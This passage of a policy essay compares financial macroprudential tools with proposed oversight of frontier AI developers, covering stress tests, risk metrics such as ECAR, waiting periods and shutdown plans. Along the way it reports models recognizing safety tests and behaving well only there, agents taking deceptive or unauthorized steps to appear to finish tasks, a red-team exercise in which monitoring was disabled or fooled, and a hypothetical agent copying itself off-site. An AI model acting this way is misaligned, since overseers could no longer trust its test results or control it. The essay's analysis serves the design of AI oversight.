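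The effect on a stress test could be large. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 5 percent of real situations of a certain kind, but recognizes 80 percent of tests as tests and always behaves well in those. Examiners will measure a rate of 1 percent. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong number. If the models of all five developers recognize the tests equally well, comparing the companies will not reveal the error.

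If examiners knew that the model recognized 80 percent of the tests, they could multiply the result by five. But a model can treat something as a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought, so the correction would be rough.

Relying less on invented situations is safer. METR put little weight on artificial tests of whether models are inclined to misbehave. It looked instead at incidents during real work, including private reports from the companies, and at cheating on difficult tasks. It found that agents routinely took deceptive or unauthorized steps to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Developers could contribute records of such incidents to a common test, and organizers could look for the same behavior at several companies.

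Organizers can also assume that a model will misbehave and test the safeguards around it. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI agent, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. Because a person played the model, the result did not depend on whether a model would have recognized the test. The same person could try the same tricks at all five developers to find out whether their monitors share a weakness.

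More realistic tests are riskier. The incidents at Irregular showed that a convincing copy of the outside world has to be properly sealed off from the real one.

### What would count as passing

AI developers have no equivalent of a bank's minimum capital ratio, and it would be a mistake to invent one too soon.

A limit on capability is one candidate, but measurements are often too imprecise to show whether a model exceeds it. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos in March 2026 and estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was at least 16 hours, with a range from 8.5 to 55, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. With a range that wide, a regulator could not have determined whether the model exceeded a 24-hour limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant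 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to argue that they are just below it. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document said the true figure was plausibly above 2. From the figures in that version, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Readers would have learned more from the number and its uncertainty than from the statement that it was below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic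 risks from them were low.

Cotra, who works at METR, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so it is too early to talk of verifying that a company is safe. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence first. This is a strong argument against certifying developers on the basis of a stress test, but a weaker one against testing how they respond to emergencies, because much of what matters there is easy to measure. For example, an examiner can time how long it takes to shut down a model and count the investigators a company expects to hire.

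The first exercises should therefore follow the Bank of England's in having no pass mark. Once the organizers know what good companies can achieve, the regulator could set minimum standards for simple tasks, such as shutting down any internal model within an hour or finding every affected system within a day. It should avoid grading companies against the average, because then most would do well even if all were unprepared.

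The industry as a whole needs a separate standard, because every company can meet its own minimums while their plans conflict. One simple measure is coverage, the share of the help in all the developers' plans that would be available. In the supplier scenario, the developers need 100 investigators and can get 30, so coverage is 30 percent. When provider A stops, coverage is 15 percent. The council could set a target of 100 percent for essential uses and accept less for everything else.

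No developer could meet such a target alone. If coverage is too low, the council would have to decide who pays to raise it, and the companies will disagree. Provider A can argue that B and C should keep more capacity free, and B and C can reply that there would be no shortage if A were smaller.

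## Designated firms, variable buffers and wind-down plans

A stress test may find the industry short of investigators or spare computing, but the finding changes little unless particular companies then have to act. Financial regulators have three main tools for making firms act. They demand more capital from the firms whose failure would do the most damage, raise the capital requirement for all banks when lending booms, and make large banks plan for their own failure. Mehta proposes an AI counterpart for each.

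### Scoring the largest banks

The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, scores the world's largest banks in five equally weighted categories: size, ties to other institutions, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border activity. A bank's score in each category is its share of the total for a worldwide sample of large banks, measured in hundredths of a percentage point.

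Suppose a bank's shares are 3 percent for size, 2.5 for ties, 5 for hard-to-replace services, 4.5 for complexity and 2.5 for cross-border activity. The average is 3.5 percent, which gives the bank a score of 350.

| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130 to 229 | 1.0% |
| 230 to 329 | 1.5% |
| 330 to 429 | 2.0% |
| 430 to 529 | 2.5% |
| 530 to 629 | 3.5% |

This bank must hold extra capital equal to 2 percent of its risk-weighted assets, or $10 billion if those assets total $500 billion. If it cuts its share of complex business from 4.5 to 3 percent, its score drops to 320 and it needs $2.5 billion less capital. The surcharge therefore gives a bank a reason to become less important to the system.

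Because the scores are shares of a total, none of them would change if every bank doubled in size at once. The surcharge is higher for some banks than for others, but it does not rise when risk grows across all of them together.

### FSOC and firms outside banking

Firms that are not banks can also threaten the system, as AIG did in 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act lets FSOC designate such a firm, which puts it under the Federal Reserve's supervision and stricter standards. The council designated four in 2013 and 2014: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. None is still designated, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Proposes Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026).

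MetLife sued, and a federal judge ruled in its favor in 2016. The judge faulted the council for ignoring what designation would cost MetLife and for not assessing how likely it was to get into serious trouble. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that the council gave up the case in 2018. The council itself lifted the designations of the other three firms. GE Capital had first sold much of its lending business, which is roughly how designation should work, but Prudential was still one of the country's largest insurers when the council released it in 2018.

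Designation is much harder to use if regulators must assess how likely a firm is to fail. A firm that looks healthy, as AIG did in 2006, will seem unlikely to fail, and once it looks weak, designating it may frighten its creditors.

FSOC's guidance has since changed with the party in power. The 2012 version started from individual firms. In 2019 the council decided to look first at risky activities across firms, and to designate a firm only if regulators could not deal with the activity. It also promised to weigh costs against benefits and to assess how likely a firm was to fall into distress. The council dropped all three commitments in 2023, and on March 25, 2026, it voted unanimously to propose restoring them.

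The 2026 proposal would also raise the threshold for what counts as a threat. The 2023 framework defines a threat as something that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy, whereas the proposal refers to "severe damage" to the broader economy. A firm under review, or its regulators, would normally get 180 days to reduce the risk before the council took the next step toward designation.

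Travis Hill, chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, supported the proposal because it is extremely hard to predict how one firm's distress would affect the system, so designation ends up "picking winners and losers". Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, written with two other groups, argues that the change would make it harder to designate dangerous firms.

The proposal does not appear to be final. According to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), the council was still working on it on July 15, and the summary of the September 29 meeting in *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) does not mention it. The 2023 guidance therefore seems to remain in force.

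The wording has made little difference, because FSOC has designated no nonbank firm since 2014 under any version. *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the financial agencies' inspectors general (CIGFO), examined FSOC's designations committee. The committee's charter required quarterly meetings, but it did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024 because it had no company to discuss. The inspectors general suggested changing the charter.

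The choice between regulating firms and regulating activities also matters for AI. A rule about an activity, such as letting a model write the code that trains its successor, would cover every developer, including those too small to be designated. But FSOC's activities-based approach works through firms' existing regulators, and frontier developers have none. Designation is more useful for these developers because it assigns them a supervisor.

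### A buffer that rises with lending

The countercyclical buffer applies to all banks that lend in a country, and it varies over time. Officials start from the credit gap, which is total lending to households and businesses as a percentage of GDP, minus its long-run trend. When the gap is between 2 and 10 percentage points, the Basel Committee's guide is

buffer = 2.5% × (credit gap − 2) / 8

The guide is zero for smaller gaps and stays at 2.5 percent for larger ones. If households and businesses owe 156 percent of GDP and the trend is 150 percent, the gap is 6 percentage points and the guide is 1.25 percent. If the bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets does all its lending in that country, it would need another $6.25 billion of capital. Officials may choose a different rate, but they have a public guide against which to explain their choice. Banks usually get up to a year to meet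 an increase, while a cut takes effect immediately.

Officials can lower capital requirements in a downturn so that banks don't have to sell assets. In the fire sale described at the start, a bank with equity of 4 and assets of 99 had to sell assets worth 19 to get back to a 5 percent ratio. If officials had lowered the requirement to 4 percent, that bank and every other bank in the same position could have kept all their assets.

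### Living wills

A living will is a bank's plan for its own failure. In the United States, the largest banks must show how they could go through bankruptcy without public money and without cutting off services that others depend on. In the usual plan, only the parent company goes bankrupt. Its shareholders and bondholders take the losses, and the subsidiaries that hold deposits and process payments stay open.

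Much of the benefit of a wind-down plan comes from writing it. A bank may discover that its payments business runs on computers belonging to a subsidiary that would close, or that hundreds of contracts end automatically if the parent fails. Lehman's executives had not worked through such questions for their thousands of subsidiaries.

Regulators can also reject a plan. In 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly rejected the plans of five large banks. When Wells Fargo's revised plan still fell short, the regulators barred the bank from setting up new international units or buying certain businesses until it fixed the problems.

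Living wills can conflict, as can the plans in a stress test. For example, two banks might each plan to sell a brokerage business to the same buyer, who can afford only one.

### How Mehta's reporting layer would work

Mehta's system covers the models that developers use internally. One layer ensures that reports of danger reach people who can act on them, and another sets requirements.

Reports can come from a developer's own testers, contractors, independent researchers or government evaluators. They cover capabilities that could help attackers, signs that a model may escape control, security breaches, and hidden flaws such as backdoors. Each report describes the evidence, where the model runs, how well the developer protects it, and its scores on three metrics.

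Suppose testers find that an internal agent has copied itself to an outside server. They report this to a government coordinator, who considers how far the damage could spread, whether the evidence confirms the copy, and whether other developers have reported anything similar. The coordinator then passes the case to a working group on loss of control. Other groups deal with cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the theft or sabotage of models.

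The group already has a playbook for such cases, covering which networks to isolate and whose access to revoke. In an extreme case, the group can go to the National Security Council. Staff from AI companies may rotate through these groups but may not work on cases involving their own employer.

This would help testers, who may not know whom to tell outside the company when they discover something alarming. Mehta's suggested coordinator is less convincing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would receive the reports, and the department's testing center would evaluate them. But the bureau also administers export controls, which forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, so developers would be reporting weaknesses to an office that can take their products off the market.

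To guard against an abusive coordinator, Mehta proposes legal limits on how officials can use the reports, an oversight board, judicial review, and an expiry date unless Congress renews the system. Separating the office that receives reports from the one that punishes would also help. American pilots, for example, report near misses to NASA rather than to their regulator.

### Three metrics and Model X

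Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective compute used in training. A is the model's autonomy, from 0 for none to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry so far. R is the model's reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect, where 1 is the reach of the most widely deployed model.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly people have attacked the model in tests. It adds up each group's hours after multiplying them by a weight for independence, ι, and a weight for access to the model, α:

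CRTH = Σ (hours × ι × α)

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how consistently the model behaves safely under attack, in unfamiliar situations and on long tasks. Mehta gives no formula for it.

The appendix applies these metrics to Model X, a hypothetical research agent that about 400 people use inside one company. Mehta chose the numbers for illustration. The model's compute is 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its autonomy is 0.70, with a range of 0.55 to 0.85 because the company has only partly disclosed which tools it can use. Its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25. Few people use the model, but it writes to a pipeline that feeds code to production systems.

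The central estimate of ECAR is 3.15 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Mehta uses the upper ends of the ranges instead, so that a company gains nothing by disclosing less:

3 × 10<sup>26</sup> × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>

Model X is in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, because its reach is uncertain. Mehta instead attributes this to the partial disclosure of tools. With reach fixed at 0.15, the highest possible ECAR is 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is below the threshold, but with autonomy fixed at 0.70 it is still above the threshold, at 5.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Under these rules, the company would do better to document where the pipeline's code goes than to list the model's tools.

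| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Models in the strictest tier need 1,000 weighted hours and an ARS of at least 0.75. Model X has 588 hours and an ARS of 0.62, because it becomes less reliable on long tasks. The company must therefore isolate it from most of the network, stop it from writing to the pipeline until an independent audit, give it no new users or tools, and pay for more outside testing. These precautions are sensible, but Mehta gives no general rule for choosing controls based on the three scores.

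### What the multiplication hides

Because ECAR multiplies compute, autonomy and reach, very different models can have the same score. A model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations of compute, autonomy of 0.1 and reach of 0.9 has an ECAR of 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and so does a model with the same compute, autonomy of 0.9 and reach of 0.1. The first might be a popular chatbot with few tools, and the second an agent with wide powers inside one company. Isolating the agent from the network would do a lot to contain it, but doing the same to the chatbot would make it useless.

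Any factor close to zero also brings the whole score close to zero. Mehta addresses this for reach by setting a minimum value of R for highly capable models, but the paper mentions no minimum for autonomy. A model that has no tools but could coach someone through making a pathogen would therefore have an ECAR near zero, however capable it was. Mehta designed the metric for misaligned models, not for misuse, and officials who use it to sort models into tiers will need to keep that limitation in mind.

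The scales for autonomy and reach cause a more serious problem because they are relative to the industry's leader. Suppose a competitor builds a system twice as autonomous as any before it. Model X's autonomy score then falls by half, and its upper estimate drops from 6.4 to 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which takes it out of the strictest tier even though the model itself has not changed.

Mehta regards this re-anchoring as appropriate for macroprudential purposes. It may be appropriate for designating firms, since the bank surcharge is also relative. But it is a mistake for tracking a build-up of risk, because all the autonomy scores would stay the same if every developer's models became twice as autonomous.

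The formula also omits two things that earlier parts of the comparison with finance suggest are important. It leaves out the number of copies of a model, although ten thousand copies can do more than ten. It also does not account for flaws that models share, so five models with a common flaw have the same total ECAR as five models with nothing in common.

A regulator could fix much of this by recording the three factors separately, with a limit for each, and measuring autonomy and reach on fixed scales. The product of the three factors would still be a rough way to rank models, so the regulator should not use it alone to decide which controls apply.

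### Important institutions and the Capability Surge Index

Mehta would apply the label "Systemically Important AI Institution" to developers, and perhaps large computing providers, whose failure would have wide consequences because of their capabilities, their concentration of computing power or the number of systems that depend on them. Requirements would then scale with the organization's overall footprint as well as with its individual models.

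There is no scoring method yet. One based on market shares, like the one used for banks, would do little to separate the handful of leading developers, because all of them would qualify. It would be more useful for including cloud companies and excluding small developers, who could not afford the paperwork.

The Capability Surge Index is Mehta's counterpart to the credit gap. It measures how fast total ECAR has been rising across the designated developers, over a window of a few weeks to a few quarters. Two faster indicators supplement it: models crossing danger thresholds that developers declared in advance, and the rate of improvement on standard tests of AI agents. Requirements would tighten for everyone when the index rose and relax when progress slowed. As with the credit gap, officials could depart from the index but would have to explain why in public.

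Mehta does not specify how the index would translate into requirements, but the bank formula is easy to adapt. For example, the testing floor could rise linearly from 1,000 to 2,000 weighted hours as yearly growth in total ECAR goes from twofold to sixfold, so fourfold growth would require 1,500 hours. These figures are invented, and a real schedule would need several years of data, or at least several generations of models.

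Since autonomy and reach are relative, total ECAR will mostly follow compute. A sudden jump in autonomy would show up only in the test results, so the results should get more weight than a supplement usually gets.

Relief also has to come at a different time than in finance. Bank regulators release the buffer when losses arrive so that banks can keep lending. An AI regulator who relaxed controls after a serious accident would probably make matters worse. Mehta would relax them during calm periods, partly in the belief that rules that sometimes loosen are more likely to survive a change of government.

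### Defenses against gaming

Large banks can use their own models to estimate how risky their assets are, and some have chosen assumptions that understate the risk. The Basel Committee responded with an output floor. If a bank's own model puts its risk-weighted assets at $300 billion and the standard method gives $500 billion, the bank must use at least 72.5 percent of the standard figure, or $362.5 billion.

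Mehta's equivalent is a set of standard tables for autonomy and reach, which any trained evaluator would apply in the same way. A developer would publish its own ECAR alongside the standard one, so outsiders could see any difference. Auditors could check the inputs, and developers could face penalties for serious misreporting. Requirements would mostly follow averages over a recent period, so a developer would gain less from timing its releases. But a model that crossed a danger threshold would trigger tighter controls at once.

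These defenses should work fairly well for facts an auditor can look up, such as whether a model is allowed to write to a production system. They are weaker for behavior, since developers can train models to pass the ARS tests and models may recognize the tests.

The testing metric has a simpler loophole. Each hour of testing by a company's own staff counts as only 0.3 of an hour, but the company can add these hours without limit. It could meet the 1,000-hour floor with about 3,334 hours of internal testing, less than two people's work for a year, without any outsider seeing the model. A separate minimum for independent testing would close this loophole.

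Mehta also worries that developers will hide progress, or hurry to pass a milestone before stricter rules apply. Gradual increases in the requirements reduce that temptation but don't remove it. A developer that conceals an internal model still avoids the requirements entirely, so a great deal depends on the audits.

### Europe's compute threshold

Mehta considers Article 51 of the EU AI Act the closest existing equivalent to designation. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Model X exceeds that threshold by a factor of 30. A provider can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

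Training compute is much easier to determine than autonomy or reach, and a developer knows it before the model is finished. But the threshold applies to each model separately, so a company could train ten models with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations each and stay below it, even though their total is nine times the limit. The duties also stay the same regardless of how many developers have exceeded the threshold or how quickly they did so. The Act therefore singles out models as the bank surcharge does banks, but it has no equivalent of the credit gap.

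### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, changed position several times during 2026 on what the law should require. In June, he wanted mandatory technical testing of frontier models, based on aircraft regulation. Such testing would oversee one model at a time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay from September, called for slower improvement in capabilities so that safety work could keep up.

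*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, made the more specific proposal that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote Amodei's description of the wait as "a control rod" for the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In FSOC's terms, this is a rule about an activity. It would not stop a company from selling the new model during the wait, only from using it to build the next one.

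The wait is fixed, but it restricts developers more when progress is fast. The table gives the share of time researchers would have to work with an older model.

| A new frontier model arrives every | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 8% | 33% |
| 90 days | 16% | 67% |
| 60 days | 23% | 100% |

No official has to notice the acceleration or vote on a response, which is an advantage over the countercyclical buffer. The effect is limited, however, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock ran the proposal through a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. These figures depend on the assumptions of one forecasting model, but the reason for the small effect seems sound.

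Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this inadequate almost beyond words. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

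A council could lengthen the wait when total ECAR is growing quickly. On a schedule like the one for bank capital, the wait might rise from 14 to 90 days as yearly growth went from twofold to sixfold, with a wait of 52 days at fourfold growth. The wait would have to apply to every developer, since a company that waits alone mostly gives its competitors time to catch up.

The rule would also need to define carefully when training ends, because a developer that trains continuously could keep using the latest version for research without ever starting the waiting period. Starting the period at the first internal use for research would be harder to avoid, provided that the data office collects records of internal use.

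### What developers now promise about stopping

Developers' own frameworks might have provided the AI equivalent of a living will. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind. Mehta notes that version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced these commitments with roadmaps for safety work and reports on risk. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but this statement of intent has no measurable trigger.

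OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several developers have similar clauses, one company's lapse can loosen standards at all of them during a race, whereas a countercyclical buffer tightens requirements during a boom.

Mehta's counterpart to the living will is a plan for safely interrupting or retiring a dangerous model. The plan should specify who can order a shutdown and how staff would find every running copy, including those at cloud companies and inside other products. It should also list the customers who could not cope without the model and what they would use instead. A regulator could reject a plan that relied on a competitor's spare capacity if several other plans relied on the same capacity. It could also stop a company from expanding its use of the model until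 the company submitted a better plan.

A failing AI developer needs a different wind-down plan from a bank's. A bank's living will protects its customers' deposits and payments, but an AI developer's most valuable asset may be its model weights, the numbers anyone would need to run a copy of its models. In a bankruptcy, creditors would want to sell the weights to the highest bidder, so the plan should establish who may buy them, who keeps them secure until then, and who pays for that security once the company has run out of money.

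## How well macroprudential supervision has worked in finance

Most of these tools have applied to banks for more than ten years, long enough to partly judge how well they work. No crisis on the scale of 2008 has followed, but such crises are rare anyway, and the Federal Reserve has had to use emergency measures to rescue markets or banks twice since 2020. Kress and Zhang give the harshest assessment, calling the macroprudential reputation of the post-2008 rules a myth.

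### Bigger versions of old tools

Kress and Zhang, law professors who both used to work at the Federal Reserve, argue that regulators mostly expanded their existing tools. They examine whether each rule addresses the ways firms affect each other or the risk that builds up over time.

| Rule | What it does | Kress and Zhang's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Basic capital requirement | Raises common equity from about 2 to 7 percent of risk-weighted assets | Microprudential |
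| Stress tests | Set a capital buffer for each large bank | Microprudential, with minor exceptions |
| Liquidity rules | Make banks hold enough easily sold assets for 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and stable funding for a year | Microprudential |
| Designation of nonbanks | Puts a firm under the Fed's supervision | Mostly microprudential, because the firm then faces bank-style rules |
| Surcharge on the largest banks | Raises capital with a bank's importance | Almost macroprudential, but too low |
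| Countercyclical buffer | Raises capital in a boom | Almost macroprudential, but unused |
| Mortgage rules | Make lenders check that borrowers can repay, and issuers of mortgage securities keep 5 percent of the risk | Almost macroprudential, but weak in a boom |
| Counterparty limits | Cap what one firm can lose if another fails | Macroprudential |
| Central clearing | Puts a clearinghouse between the two sides of a trade | Macroprudential |

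Some evidence supports the worry that a common stress test makes banks more alike. Kress and Zhang cite two studies that found that large American banks became more similar after the tests began.

The surcharge is too low partly because the Fed chose to assume in its formula that a bank with twice the score would do twice the damage by failing. The Fed acknowledged at the time that the true damage was probably more than double. Kress and Zhang note that other choices pushed American surcharges above those of comparable foreign banks.

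The mortgage rules rely on lenders' judgment. In a housing boom, lenders expect prices to keep rising, so they see little danger in lending to a weak borrower or in keeping 5 percent of the risk. Many countries instead limit the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house, which works even if everyone is too optimistic. No American regulator has the authority to impose such a limit on all mortgages.

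The two rules that pass the test both deal with links between firms. A bank with at least $250 billion in assets may not have more than 25 percent of its core capital at risk with any one company, and the limit between two of the most important banks is 15 percent. If one of those banks had $60 billion of core capital, it could therefore lose at most $9 billion if another failed. The Fed expected the rule to remove about $100 billion of such exposures.

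Central clearing shortens chains of debt. Suppose A owes B 10, B owes C 10 and C owes A 10. If B fails, C may not get its money and may then be unable to pay A. With a clearinghouse, each firm owes the clearinghouse 10 and is owed 10 by it, so the debts cancel. Clearinghouses handled about 15 percent of swaps in 2007. By 2021 they handled 78 percent of interest rate swaps and 62 percent of credit default swaps, the kind of contract that ruined AIG. Some scholars worry that central clearing moves the danger into the clearinghouses.

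The line between the categories is less sharp than the thesis suggests. American banks have had limits on lending to a single borrower since 1906, so the counterparty rule is also an enlarged version of an old tool. Unlike the old limits, it covers derivatives and whole banking groups. Kress and Zhang accept that one rule can serve both purposes. They also say that the reforms as a whole made the system safer, and admit that they called the rules macroprudential in earlier work.

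The more important question is what the rules missed, and Kress and Zhang examine three episodes.

### Archegos, 2021

Archegos was a family office, a private firm that invests one family's wealth. It bet on a small number of companies through total return swaps with several large banks. Under each swap, the bank paid Archegos any gain in a company's shares, and Archegos paid the bank any loss. Each bank protected itself by buying the shares.

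Each bank's exposure to Archegos looked safe when considered alone. In a hypothetical example, five banks each hold 4 percent of a company's shares as protection in case Archegos stops paying, and each believes it could sell its shares within a few days. But if Archegos did stop paying, all five would want to sell their combined 20 percent of the company at the same time.

In the spring of 2021, ViacomCBS said it needed new capital, and its shares, which were Archegos's largest bet, fell by more than 25 percent. Archegos ran out of cash, the banks sold their holdings, and those that sold more slowly lost the most. The banks lost more than $10 billion in total, including $5.4 billion at Credit Suisse.

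A supervisor with every bank's swap records, sorted by client, could have added up the bets before they failed. Nobody had those records, partly because the Dodd-Frank Act exempted family offices from disclosure, so supervisors did nothing beforehand. Neither macroprudential rule would have helped much, because the counterparty limit applies to each bank separately and the clearing requirement covers only certain interest rate and credit default swaps.

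The collapse of Archegos is good evidence of a blind spot, but it did not set off a wider crisis. The banks absorbed the losses, and Credit Suisse raised almost $2 billion of new capital and survived until 2023.

### The panic of March 2020

When the pandemic began, investors around the world rushed to sell US Treasury securities for cash. Large banks' trading arms normally buy in such moments and resell later, but this time they held back, and two post-2008 rules gave them reason to.

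One rule requires banks to hold capital against all assets, even safe ones. Suppose a bank has $5 of capital and $100 of assets, and the requirement is 5 percent. If it borrows $10 to buy Treasuries, its ratio drops to about 4.5 percent, although it has taken on hardly any risk. The rule made each bank protect its own ratio in a way that harmed the market, as happens in a fire sale.

The other was the 30-day liquidity rule. It lets banks use their liquid assets in a crisis, and on March 17 regulators publicly urged them to do so. But banks publish their liquidity ratios, and none wanted to look weaker than its competitors. According to research that Kress and Zhang cite, the average bank increased its margin above the requirement by about 10 percentage points.

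Supervisors could have foreseen the banks' reaction, though not the pandemic's timing. Critics had warned since the liquidity rule's beginnings about a decade earlier that banks would hoard liquidity. In an exercise like the Bank of England's system-wide scenario, supervisors could have asked the large dealers how many Treasuries they would buy in a panic and compared the answers with what investors might sell.

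The Fed ended the panic by buying Treasuries, in larger amounts than during the 2008 crisis, and by temporarily excluding them from the capital rule. Several other countries, including India, South Korea and Mexico, temporarily lowered their liquidity requirements, which was probably more useful than urging banks to fall below an unchanged requirement. These measures worked at the level of the whole system, but they came after the market had broken down.

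### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

About 94 percent of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were uninsured, because most of its customers were technology companies with far more than the insured limit of $250,000. The bank had put much of their money into government bonds during the pandemic. When the Fed raised interest rates in 2022, older bonds lost value because they paid less than new ones, and the bank had about $15 billion of losses not yet recorded in its profits. Customers noticed and withdrew their money all at once. The bank's failure in March 2023 was the second-largest in American history up to that point.

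Depositors then rushed to withdraw money from other banks with many uninsured deposits. The Fed opened an emergency lending program for all banks, and the government guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which had also failed.

The information was available this time. Banks report their uninsured deposits, so a supervisor could have listed the banks that resembled Silicon Valley Bank before the run. On February 28, less than two weeks before the failure, the chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation said in a speech that unrecorded losses across all banks totaled more than $620 billion, but nobody combined that figure with the deposit reports and acted on them.

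The failure of Silicon Valley Bank only partly supports the case for macroprudential supervision. An examiner looking at that bank alone could have seen that nearly all its deposits could leave within days and that its bonds had lost a great deal of value, so ordinary microprudential supervision failed first. Supervisors needed a system-wide view to see which other banks the panic would reach.

### What more than 6,000 estimates show

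Case studies tend to cover failures, since panics that were prevented are rarely written about. *Effects of Macroprudential Policy* (Araujo, Patnam and colleagues, 2020) takes a broader view, collecting 6,627 estimates from 58 studies. Most of the estimates measure how lending or house prices changed in the year after a country tightened a rule.

The studies use different units, so the IMF team divided each effect by the outcome's standard deviation, a measure of how much the outcome normally varies. The team then averaged the results, giving more weight to precise estimates. In the table, "unclear" means the average could easily be zero.

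| Rule tightened | Effect on total credit | Effect on household credit | Effect on house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on a loan relative to the property's value | −0.065 | −0.061 | −0.007 (unclear) |
| Limit on debt payments relative to income | −0.063 | −0.052 | +0.001 (unclear) |
| Capital requirement | −0.065 | −0.030 (unclear) | −0.042 |
| Liquidity rules | −0.139 | not estimated | not estimated |

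These effects are real but modest. Studies that compare countries typically find a reduction of 0.05 standard deviations, or about 0.6 percentage points of yearly credit growth, so lending that would have grown by 10 percent grows by 9.4 percent. Studies of individual banks and companies typically find a larger effect of 0.15 standard deviations, or about 4.5 percentage points of quarterly credit growth.

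Kress and Zhang treat the limit on mortgages relative to house values as a model macroprudential tool. The limit reduced borrowing but had no clear effect on house prices within a year, so there is little support here for using it to stop a housing bubble. It may still be worthwhile, because households with smaller mortgages are less likely to default when prices fall.

Araujo and colleagues also found that housing measures had much larger effects on credit in emerging markets (0.153 standard deviations) than in samples that included advanced economies (0.034). Tightening worked more reliably than loosening. In the 13 studies that compared them directly, 61 percent of the estimates for tightening were statistically significant, compared with 37 percent for loosening. That fits March 2020, when banks did not use the liquid assets that regulators had told them to use.

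Most of the studies record only whether a country tightened a rule, not by how much. The larger figure for liquidity rules may therefore reflect bigger changes in those rules. Nearly 80 percent of the country-level studies were also too imprecise to detect an effect of 0.05 reliably. *Macroprudential Policy Effects* (Biljanovska, Chen and colleagues, 2023), another IMF review published three years later, similarly cautioned that much remained to be learned about how effects differ between countries, tools and periods.

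A more basic problem is that supervisors want fewer and milder crises, not slower lending, and only a few studies in the IMF collection measure the probability of a crisis. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) reports that a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. At that rate, a country with useless rules would have about a 70 percent chance of going 15 years without a crisis. If good rules halved the yearly risk, the chance would rise to about 84 percent, so 15 years without a crisis is very weak evidence that the rules work.

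Pooling data from many countries adds less evidence than it might seem to, because crises like the one in 2008 hit many of them at once. Studies of credit growth can also miss a benefit, because a capital buffer that has no effect on lending in a boom may still keep a bank from failing in the bust.

### Lending that moves elsewhere

A rule on banks gives borrowers a reason to borrow elsewhere. Araujo and colleagues found that lending by foreign banks and nonbank firms rose when countries tightened their rules. For liquidity rules, credit falls by 0.13 standard deviations in bank-level studies, while this other lending rises by 0.06 to 0.08. By the researchers' rough subtraction, the net reduction is about 0.05, so more than half of the effect may be offset. These figures rest on only 59 estimates of this shift, known as leakage.

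Housing measures leaked much less, at about 0.005 standard deviations. That may be because borrowers can't escape a limit on the loan itself as easily by changing lenders, at least where the limit applies to all lenders. But a household can still take out a consumer loan to help pay for a house, and the figures for foreign and nonbank lending might not include that loan.

The American countercyclical buffer would be fairly easy to avoid. When Kress and Zhang wrote, it covered 16 banking groups with more than $250 billion in assets, but not the more than 4,700 smaller banks or any nonbank lender. Kress and Zhang would extend it to all banks, but it would still not cover nonbank lenders.

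### A buffer nobody raises

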